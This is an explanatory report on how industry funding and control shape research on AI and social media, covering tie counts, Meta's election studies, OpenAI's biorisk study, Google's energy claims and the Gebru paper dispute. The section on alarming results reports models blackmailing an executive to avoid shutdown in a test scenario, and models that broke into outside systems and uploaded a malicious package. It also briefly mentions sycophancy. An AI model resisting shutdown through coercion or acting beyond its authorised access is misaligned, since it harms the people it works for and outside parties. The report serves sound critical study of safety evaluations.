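| Influence over universities and events | Imperial Tobacco withdrew money from a law conference after students helped bring charges against a shop chain for selling tobacco to a minor | All but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation |
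| Influence over research questions | The research council paid for basic cancer research instead of work on smoking | Professors who want company grants have a reason to propose what companies like |
| Sympathetic academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on passive smoking | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to the US Congress without mentioning who had paid for it |

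Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies are trying to influence academics, because they have no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits. They think money can influence academics without anyone intending it. They also admit that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly because it provokes disgust. Computer scientists who commented on early drafts had thought peer review was enough protection. The comparison made readers take the problem more seriously, but it isn't evidence about AI.

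Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, 49 of whom had published on AI ethics or fairness since 2015. They found enough information to classify 33 of the 49. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had at some point won a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships, the number rose to 32 (97%). Both percentages leave out the 16 professors who could not be classified, so they may not hold for all 49.

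Any ties the other 16 had are unknown, so the true share of the 49 with company grants is between 39% and 71%, and the share with any tie is between 65% and 98%.

Companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers. Among professors at these universities who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had won company money, also 58%. The simplest explanation is that companies fund AI researchers in general, some of whom write about ethics. The money could still affect what they write, but it isn't a sign of a campaign to win over critics.

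Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie. They acknowledge that four elite universities can't represent all of academia. One of the two had interned at Google, which would count as a tie under their own definition, but he still criticised the company.

### Social media research in leading journals

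Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) counted company ties more thoroughly in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, but in a neighbouring field. Meta, Google and Microsoft work on both social media and AI, and researchers in both fields often need data that companies hold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals for disclosable ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These were funding, collaboration or employment within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, which ranged from the previous three to five years.

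Forty-nine percent of the papers had a disclosable tie, but readers could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

Past collaboration with a company's employees counts as a tie and was the most common kind, while employment was rare. A paper counts as having ties if even one author has one, which helps explain how half the papers can have ties when only 21% of the authors do. The tie can be to a company that the paper doesn't discuss, so a study of Twitter would count if one of its authors had previously written a paper with a Microsoft researcher. But the mix of ties was similar whether or not authors had disclosed them, so forgetting that collaboration counts doesn't fully explain the missing disclosures.

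The search also missed much of the company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Of the 80 editors, 34% had a disclosable tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 79.9% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie, with a range of 74% to 85%. They knew of ties among authors or editors for 194 papers. Journals rarely name reviewers, but 82 reviewers had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had ties. If anonymous reviewers are similar and each paper had two, the chance that at least one had a tie is about 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). That would add about 52 of the remaining 101 papers and bring the total to 83%, slightly above the published estimate.

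Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical, so the reviewers' part of the estimate is uncertain. More importantly, the 80% means only that at least one of the several people who wrote or judged a typical paper had recently dealt with one of four large companies. The companies could still have had no effect on most of the papers.

The pattern of topics is better evidence of agenda bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups according to which earlier work they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, much of which consists of experiments on people sharing false headlines. They were sparse in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves. The other three groups (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis) were close to average. We would expect this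 pattern if companies preferred research that attributes problems to users. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether ties changed researchers' interests or whether companies chose researchers whose interests already suited them, which is called industrial selection.

Company support was also concentrated, with the top tenth of authors accounting for 79% of all years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a company tie, so a journal may struggle to find an experienced reviewer without one. Two of the four people who did the study disclosed small ties of their own, including conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

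### How the definition changes the total

Other researchers have used narrower definitions on AI papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked only at where authors worked. Of 58,687 papers on language technology, 28% had at least one author at a company, and the share peaked at 36% in 2022. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry. Much "company research" in this field is therefore also university research, which makes comparisons between the two harder to interpret.

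In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that about 10% of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company money, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit money. The true share with company money is probably higher, since the study relied on acknowledgments and some authors leave out their funders.

The full title of that paper also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded research, meaning that such papers tend to cite one another. The results don't really support this. Company-funded papers did tend to cite papers with the same type of funding, but publicly funded papers and papers without funding did so even more.

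| What counts as a tie | Sample | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Any company funding or job, at any time in a career | 49 professors who had published on AI ethics | 65% to 98% |
| A company grant or award, at any time in a career | The same 49 professors | 39% to 71% |
| Funding, collaboration or employment in the previous three to five years | 295 papers on social media | 49% |
| An author who works at a company | 58,687 papers on language technology | 28% |
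| Company money in the acknowledgements | 49,811 papers at AI conferences | 10% |

The samples differ too, but the definitions probably explain most of the range. People who repeat these figures often leave out the definitions. Princeton CITP's blog post *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* puts the share of computer science professors who receive industry funding at 84%. This appears to be Abdalla and Abdalla's figure for professors of all kinds at their four universities, which counts anyone who had ever had a company internship.

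According to the same post, five of the ten most widespread sponsors of computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021 were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who has helped run such conferences, replied that sponsorship isn't control. At the conferences he knew, registration fees covered the core costs, and company money paid for extras such as student travel. But he agreed that academics need to act as a counterweight on questions about the power of technology companies, and that companies should have no say in the details of such research.

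### How academics work around companies, and with them

For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia to learn how they experience company influence. All belonged to university research networks with "AI" in their branding.

Some interviewees had changed their research to match what companies wanted. Others described their existing projects in terms that would appeal to companies, or argued for a broader definition of AI that included their own work. Academics who do either of these can take company money and still study much the same question. Berman and colleagues don't report how many interviewees responded in each way, so we can't tell which response was more common.

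Much of the pressure came from universities and public funders, which reward academics for partnering with companies. Short-term contracts add to the pressure, because people who may need a job in industry have a reason to stay on good terms with companies. Several interviewees were less worried about companies interfering than about companies losing interest. One said that as public funders withdrew from the humanities, researchers there were "rebranding themselves" as specialists in AI ethics. Public money doesn't guarantee independence, since a government can make company approval a condition of a successful career.

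### Data, models and computing credits

Academics who refuse company money may still need a company's data or models. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to expose harm must accept a conflict of interest. Their argument is true of research on usage records, but not of tests on released chatbots. A company that controls access can also favour some researchers over others without paying anyone.

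Companies also give academics credits for free use of their models or cloud computers. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) studied 104,226 papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to involve an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Closed models are available only through the company's service, so outsiders can't inspect them, and nobody can repeat an experiment once the company withdraws the model.

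This is weak evidence that credits steer researchers. Only 940 papers acknowledged them, and people with OpenAI credits will naturally use OpenAI's models. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan limited their analysis to papers with complete data on authors' countries, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Donated hardware and supercomputer time, which researchers can use to run any model, were associated with slightly more use of open-weight models.

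Dependence on closed models is growing, but from a low level. Among papers that used or built on a model, the share involving an open-weight model fell from 96% to 92%. The change was largest in poorer countries, where the share of such papers relying on models available only through a company's service rose from 0.4% to 10%. Trišović and Sivaloganathan disclosed using OpenAI credits and receiving funding from Microsoft and Open Philanthropy.

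### Philanthropists and the researchers they choose

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on an effective altruism forum. Researchers who lose Coefficient Giving's support may have few other funders to turn to. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a move towards raising money from more donors, but this doesn't give researchers more choice if the same staff still pick the grantees.

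Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded the organisation. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If the non-profit still holds the shares, a rise in Anthropic's share price would still increase the money available for causes the couple support.

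A funder's beliefs can matter as much as its investments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* attributes much of the safety field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing human extinction as a priority. A funder that considers AI an extreme danger will tend to support researchers who agree. This is another form of industrial selection, but it could exaggerate the danger instead of hiding it. To its credit, Open Philanthropy paid a team to examine the beliefs about AI behind its priorities. Carlsmith, who led that team, discusses his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*.

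Funders, outside researchers and company staff often come from the same circles, which could make them reluctant to criticise one another. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. But shared origins haven't prevented open conflict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

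Money from AI companies' shares could soon make philanthropy less independent of the companies. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and about half of its employees take part in its donation-matching scheme. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund it will wholly own. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund, and says its safety research will stay inside the company. If founders and employees give to outside safety groups, those groups will depend on people whose wealth comes from the companies the groups are supposed to check.

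In AI ethics, Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report that Schmidt took advice on which academic ethicists his private foundation should fund. Asking for advice is normal, and one example shows little about the field, but it raises the same question of who chooses the critics. Funders also choose which subjects to support. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that grant programmes from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute mainly supported technical work on alignment. Outside researchers who depend on such grants are unlikely to fill the gap that companies leave in research on users.

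Philanthropic influence is harder to measure than company influence because researchers haven't counted it separately. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would treat an academic funded entirely by Coefficient Giving grants as independent. Gnewuch and Ruas would group that academic's papers with publicly funded ones, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan would group them with company-funded ones.

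## Where company findings have been checked by outsiders

Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of AI companies' papers with those of independent papers on the same questions, so AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane review of drug trials. The evidence comes from a handful of company findings that outsiders re-examined. In most cases the numbers held up fairly well, and the dispute was over what the company had chosen to measure or how it described the result.

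The large counts of AI papers compare things other than the papers' conclusions. Gnewuch and colleagues looked at who cites whom, and Reuel and colleagues looked at how much developers report. Bosten and Kleinberg counted authors' employers. Only 1,574 of the 58,687 papers they covered, or 2.7%, had company authors alone, which is one obstacle to comparing conclusions.

Researchers might be able to use Reuel and colleagues' sample to check whether a model scores better in its maker's tests than in other people's. Twenty of the sample's 248 later sources came from developers who had tested their own model alongside other companies' models.

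### Facebook's feed and the 2020 election

The most closely examined company research is about social media. Before the 2020 US election, Meta (then called Facebook) and outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which some users saw the newest posts first, instead of posts picked and ranked by the usual algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not change significantly over three months. The researchers concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarisation.

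Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election, meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Users who kept the algorithm therefore saw an unusually restrictive version of it for part of the experiment.

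Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much the emergency changes mattered. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the newest-first feed, so the emergency changes could account for a good part of that difference.

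By a rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but the difference would have been smaller than the paper implied. Suppose the changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the algorithmic feed. If they applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of 41% less. If they applied only to the seven weeks of the experiment that followed the election, it would have shown about 32% less.

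Even these figures are uncertain. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election falsehoods may have affected their estimate. More importantly, their data can't show what people's attitudes would have been under the ordinary algorithm.

The original paper partly addresses the criticism. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have learned from this general caution that the ranking system had changed halfway through the study. The editors of *Science*, which published the paper, wrote an editorial to make the problem more prominent, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

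Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. This implies that Meta made the changes because of the study, but there is no evidence of that, and the disputed election gave Meta an obvious reason to act. The comparison does identify a weakness in registering studies in advance, since Meta did not have to register changes to its product even though the academics had registered their experiment.

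The check also depended on Meta, because Bagchi and colleagues used a dataset that the company supplied to researchers and had not updated since 2022. Nobody can therefore repeat their analysis for a later election. Outsiders also have no independent way to verify such data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that academics published several papers from Meta's data before anyone discovered that a large share of users was missing.

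An independent experiment on X came closer to a replication. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active users in the United States in 2023. They moved some users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, and others in the opposite direction. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on political views, much as in the Meta experiment. According to Nature Asia, switching it on made users' policy priorities more conservative and made them more likely to follow conservative activists.

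The results suggest that the Meta study's finding was sound but answered a narrower question than many readers assumed. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the earlier experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views. Switching the algorithm off may not undo that influence, as with the short breaks from social media described earlier. The X experiment involved a different platform and a different year, 2023, so the effect on Facebook might be smaller or absent. The second half of the experiment would also have been hard to run on Facebook, where the algorithm was the default, so the choice of design is weak evidence that Meta steered the research.

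### "Independence by permission"

The academics had anticipated doubts about their independence and asked Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project. He sat in on about 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people from both sides. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the work was trustworthy but that the project, which he described as "independence by permission", should not be a model for other collaborations.

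Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company, and their lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could not block results. It could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

Academics who work with Meta often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data about individual users. These academics declined to do so and took no money from Meta, so they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. This kept them financially independent, but they relied more heavily on Meta's staff to tell them what was in the data.

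Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one incident that fit this description. One paper's team had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that providing such data would have been possible, and that another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. On questions of method, he found Meta's researchers eager to help.

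Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they expected to show the smallest effects. As a result, many early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division. But these papers were also the quickest to finish, because they required merging fewer kinds of data, and the academics agreed to the order. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Wagner on how a cynic might read the decision, though what he saw fits both the cynical reading and the practical one.

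The clearest distortion came after the research was finished. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first four papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected, and Wagner thought it was right to. As with the drug trials, the stated conclusion went further than the results, which came from three-month experiments in one country. Here, though, readers could compare the company's statement with papers it didn't control.

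Wagner's written commentary is harsher than his interview. According to Times Higher Education, he wrote that independence by permission "is not independent at all". That seems too strong, since the project's academics could publish whatever they found. But Meta did influence the project, mostly by setting its agenda. It decided that the project would exist, that it would cover only the United States, and that the researchers could not invent new versions of the feed to test.

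### Did Meta apply a double standard?

As described earlier, Bak-Coleman and colleagues accuse Meta of using a lenient cut-off (p < 0.1) for benefits and a stricter one for a possible effect on votes. This charge is more serious because it concerns findings, but the original papers support only a small part of it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported the result about votes in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and compared them with others who stayed off for one week. The Facebook experiment had 19,857 participants and the Instagram experiment had 15,585.

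Allcott and colleagues measured eight main outcomes on each platform. If leaving a platform had no effect on any of them, 16 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 more than half the time. They therefore used adjusted values, called Q-values, which limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In a plan registered on 22 September 2020, before they had the data, they committed to a cut-off of Q < 0.05 for every test.

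| Effect of leaving Facebook | P | Q | Is the result welcome to Meta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less political participation, mostly online | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Probably |
| Less knowledge of the news | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Yes |
| Less trust in political information on Facebook | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | No |
| Fewer net votes for Donald Trump | 0.015 | 0.076 | No |
| Better at telling true claims from false ones | 0.012 | 0.132 | No |
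| Less hostility towards the other party | 0.049 | 0.189 | No |
| Less political knowledge overall | 0.069 | 0.190 | Yes |

The adjustment removed three results that would have passed the usual 0.05 cut-off, all of them unwelcome to Meta. The rule does not appear to have been chosen to favour Meta, because the academics had the final say over the plan and nobody could have known at that stage which results would fall just short. It would also have removed welcome results of the same strength. The overall loss of knowledge, a result Meta would have liked, would have passed at p < 0.1 but failed under this rule.

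Allcott and colleagues also disclosed the result about votes, saying in their abstract that leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call it a 2.6% reduction, but the number would also fit if 1.3% of Trump's voters had switched to Joe Biden. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero before adjustment, so the effect is possible but unproven, and it would be wrong to report it as no effect.

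The other half of the charge, about the lenient cut-off, is weaker. That cut-off appears in *Social network activity and social well-being* (Burke, Marlow and Lento, 2010), a survey of 1,193 Facebook users by two Facebook employees and a Carnegie Mellon University researcher that is ten years older than the election study. In the slides presenting it, the results table marks p-values below 0.1 with a dot, but the text describes the two relevant dotted results as "no relationship". One would have been good for Facebook and the other bad. The benefits that Burke and colleagues did claim had p-values below 0.05. They also reported that people who mostly read other people's posts felt lonelier (p < 0.001).

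Bak-Coleman and colleagues have better support for their claim that Meta's research on voter turnout used the ordinary 0.05 cut-off without such an adjustment. The result about votes would have been significant by that standard. But this is poor evidence of a double standard, because different people wrote those papers years apart, and academics whom Meta couldn't overrule set the stricter rule.

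The same collaboration later published a result unfavorable to Meta. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for six weeks became slightly happier and less anxious and depressed than those who left for one week. The improvement was 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, but their publication shows that the academics' right to publish had practical value. Disputes about research Meta did without outside authors have mostly been about studies it allegedly suppressed.

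### OpenAI's test of biological risk

A similar argument about statistics began over AI in January 2024, when OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The study tested whether the company's model GPT-4 would help someone plan a biological attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biology PhDs with laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the participants could use only the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

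Graders marked the participants' answers out of 10. With GPT-4, experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on average and students' was 0.25 points higher. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes at once. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome it tested.

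The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the study deeply worrying in an essay the following month and objected to the correction. His objection was reasonable, because correcting for multiple tests guards against false alarms but also makes real effects easier to miss. A false alarm in a drug trial means selling a useless drug, but in a study of whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect is the more dangerous mistake. Meta's correction raises the same issue, although a wrong answer there would have done less damage.

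The sample size mattered more than the correction. With about 25 experts in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. A smaller but still worrying effect would usually have gone undetected, even without the correction. OpenAI was fairly cautious and described the result as inconclusive and a starting point for more research, so people who took "not significant" to mean "safe" went further than the company had.

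An independent study from the same month gives OpenAI's finding some support. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Neither study found a significant effect, which is some reason to think that OpenAI hadn't hidden a large one. But both studies were small, so they are poor evidence that there was no effect.

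OpenAI rated its later models as more dangerous. On its own scale, it rated o1-preview, released in September 2024, as medium risk for chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology and added safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

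The later models were more capable, so these ratings don't show that the 2024 study was wrong. They do count against the idea that OpenAI would always find its products harmless. OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof between 2024, when it looked for significant evidence of danger, and 2025, when it added protections because it couldn't rule danger out. Which standard a company uses can matter more in judging a safety claim than any number in the report.

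### Google's energy figures

Energy use is easier to measure than political attitudes or biological risk, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that developing one language model released about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of that came from an automated search for a good design. Newspapers compared the figure to the lifetime emissions of five cars.

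Google had carried out the search, and in 2021 its researchers and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They put the true figure at about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the estimate. The figure was lower mainly because the search had used a much smaller model than the final one, but also because Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than the estimate had assumed.

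Google's correction was probably right, even though it suited the company. The outsiders had made reasonable assumptions about facts that Google knew and they didn't. A reader who gave more weight to the 2019 estimate because it was independent would have been further from the truth. But Google could have prevented the mistake by publishing the energy figure with the original research. The energy used by one search is also weak evidence of how much AI uses in total.

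The dispute later moved from training models to running them. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries published an outside estimate of about 3 watt-hours for each ChatGPT request. By February 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical request. That August Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which gave 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app, along with 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. Google's energy figure is close to Epoch AI's, although the two describe different products.

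Critics, including de Vries and the engineer Shaolei Ren, mostly objected to what Google had left out. The water figure covered data-centre cooling but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The carbon figure included the benefit of clean energy Google had bought, so it was lower than one based on the local power supply. Google also gave no total number of prompts, so nobody could work out how much energy the app used overall.

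Google's choice of the median also matters. Suppose nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long, difficult prompt uses 10. The median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.2, five times as high. Google had a fair reason to use the median, since it describes a typical request better when a few are extreme. But someone who wants to know how AI affects the electricity grid needs the average or the total, and the published figure gives neither.

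In 2021 Google corrected a mistake that had made it look bad, and in 2025 it published a favorable number that was probably accurate. Outsiders could only partly check the correction and the number because Google owns the meters.

### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the underlying models behaved. Both published the results that August.

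Each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in many of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. It also found that models from both companies, except o3, sometimes flattered users too much. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In a test of factual accuracy, those models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful.

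A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to report them, which makes its praise fairly convincing. But the two companies sell similar products and would both suffer if the public lost confidence in AI, so neither has much reason to develop a test that would make both look bad. Each also agreed to the exercise in advance. Anthropic warned that its own models may have had an advantage because it had used the same kinds of test while developing them. The exercise was a better check than a company testing its own models, but not as good as giving independent evaluators ongoing access.

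### Alarming results

The cases so far concern findings that might be too reassuring, but AI companies also publish findings that make their products look dangerous. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, a model managing the company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

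The researchers said that they had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also released their code, so outsiders could check the percentages, though interpreting them is harder. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that the model wasn't using blackmail just because it recognised a test, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

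Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), comparing it to 1970s research on teaching apes language. The enthusiastic scientists in that field read too much into striking anecdotes and often worked without proper controls. A scenario built to produce blackmail can show that a model is capable of it, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. The 96% figure depends on the test's design, much as a drug trial's result can depend on a comparison chosen to favour the drug, except that here the design makes the company's product look worse.

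Anthropic's account of real incidents is stronger evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

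Readers have good reason to believe that the break-ins happened, since Anthropic had little to gain by inventing attacks on other people's systems. But admitting them doesn't make its finding of no concealment more reliable. That finding deserves more scrutiny because it helps the company, recklessness being a less frightening fault than deceit, and because Anthropic was judging its own models from its own records. The account also leaves out a separate case that British government testers reported.

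Some critics argue that AI companies benefit even from admitting that their models are dangerous, because the admission advertises the models' power and frightens politicians into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. The next month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released many open models, so it also had an interest in how they were regulated.

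The argument is plausible for reports that a model is good at hacking, which may impress investors. It is less convincing for reports of blackmail, since few businesses would want an email assistant that might do this, or for reports of a test that a company accidentally connected to the internet. The argument about regulation also fits poorly with California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, although it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic and few start-ups. Nobody has produced internal documents showing that an AI company published a safety finding to frighten legislators. Tobacco companies' files contained plans of that sort, so the lack of such documents is slight evidence against the argument, but no court has forced AI companies to open their files.

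Motives are hard to infer because a large company has several at once. If a model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, the sales staff may see the finding as an advertisement, the lawyers may see it as a liability, and the policy staff may see it as an argument for a law they already support. The researchers may sincerely believe that the public needs to know. At a tobacco company, nearly everyone in these roles would have wanted to hear that smoking was harmless, so the direction of bias was easier to predict than it is for AI safety papers as a group.

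A company's interest is easier to predict for a particular decision. When a company is about to release a model, it gains from a finding that the model is safe enough, and a contrary finding could cost it months of sales. The claim that the model is safe enough is therefore the one most like the tobacco industry's claims, even if the same company published alarming research the week before. Alarming research on a model already on sale, or on models in general, puts much less money at risk, so a company's willingness to publish it is only weak evidence of how the company would judge a borderline case before a release.

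## Disputes over what company researchers may publish

Most of what outsiders know about how technology companies control their researchers' papers comes from a few disputes at Google, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These disputes provide good evidence that companies have reworded papers and ordered researchers to withdraw them. The evidence that a company has hidden a finding of harm is more contested, and the best of it concerns Meta's research on social media and virtual reality, not AI. All of the disputes became public because somebody complained, leaked or sued, so they can't show how often companies interfere.

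### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, had not, so they decided to write a paper together. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Mitchell, three others from the Google team and one of Bender's students joined them. Google already used a large language model, BERT, in its search engine.

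In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) drew on earlier studies and reported no new experiments. The title compares a language model to a parrot, which repeats words without knowing what they mean. They argued that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change benefit least from the models. They also argued that text from the internet over-represents dominant groups, that developers collect too much of it to check, and that the race for higher test scores diverts effort from research that might lead to real understanding of language. In their view, a model can mislead people, because they read meaning into fluent text, and can repeat abuse it has learned. They advised developers to consider environmental and financial costs first and to collect only as much data as they could document.

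Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring. An academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

Managers knew about the paper early on. Gebru had mentioned it to Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, who replied that he would learn from reading it. According to Vice, she submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. The authors then sent it to a conference.

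On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's supposed faults, but Kacholia had told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. By Gebru's account, the document said that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking what she could change. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

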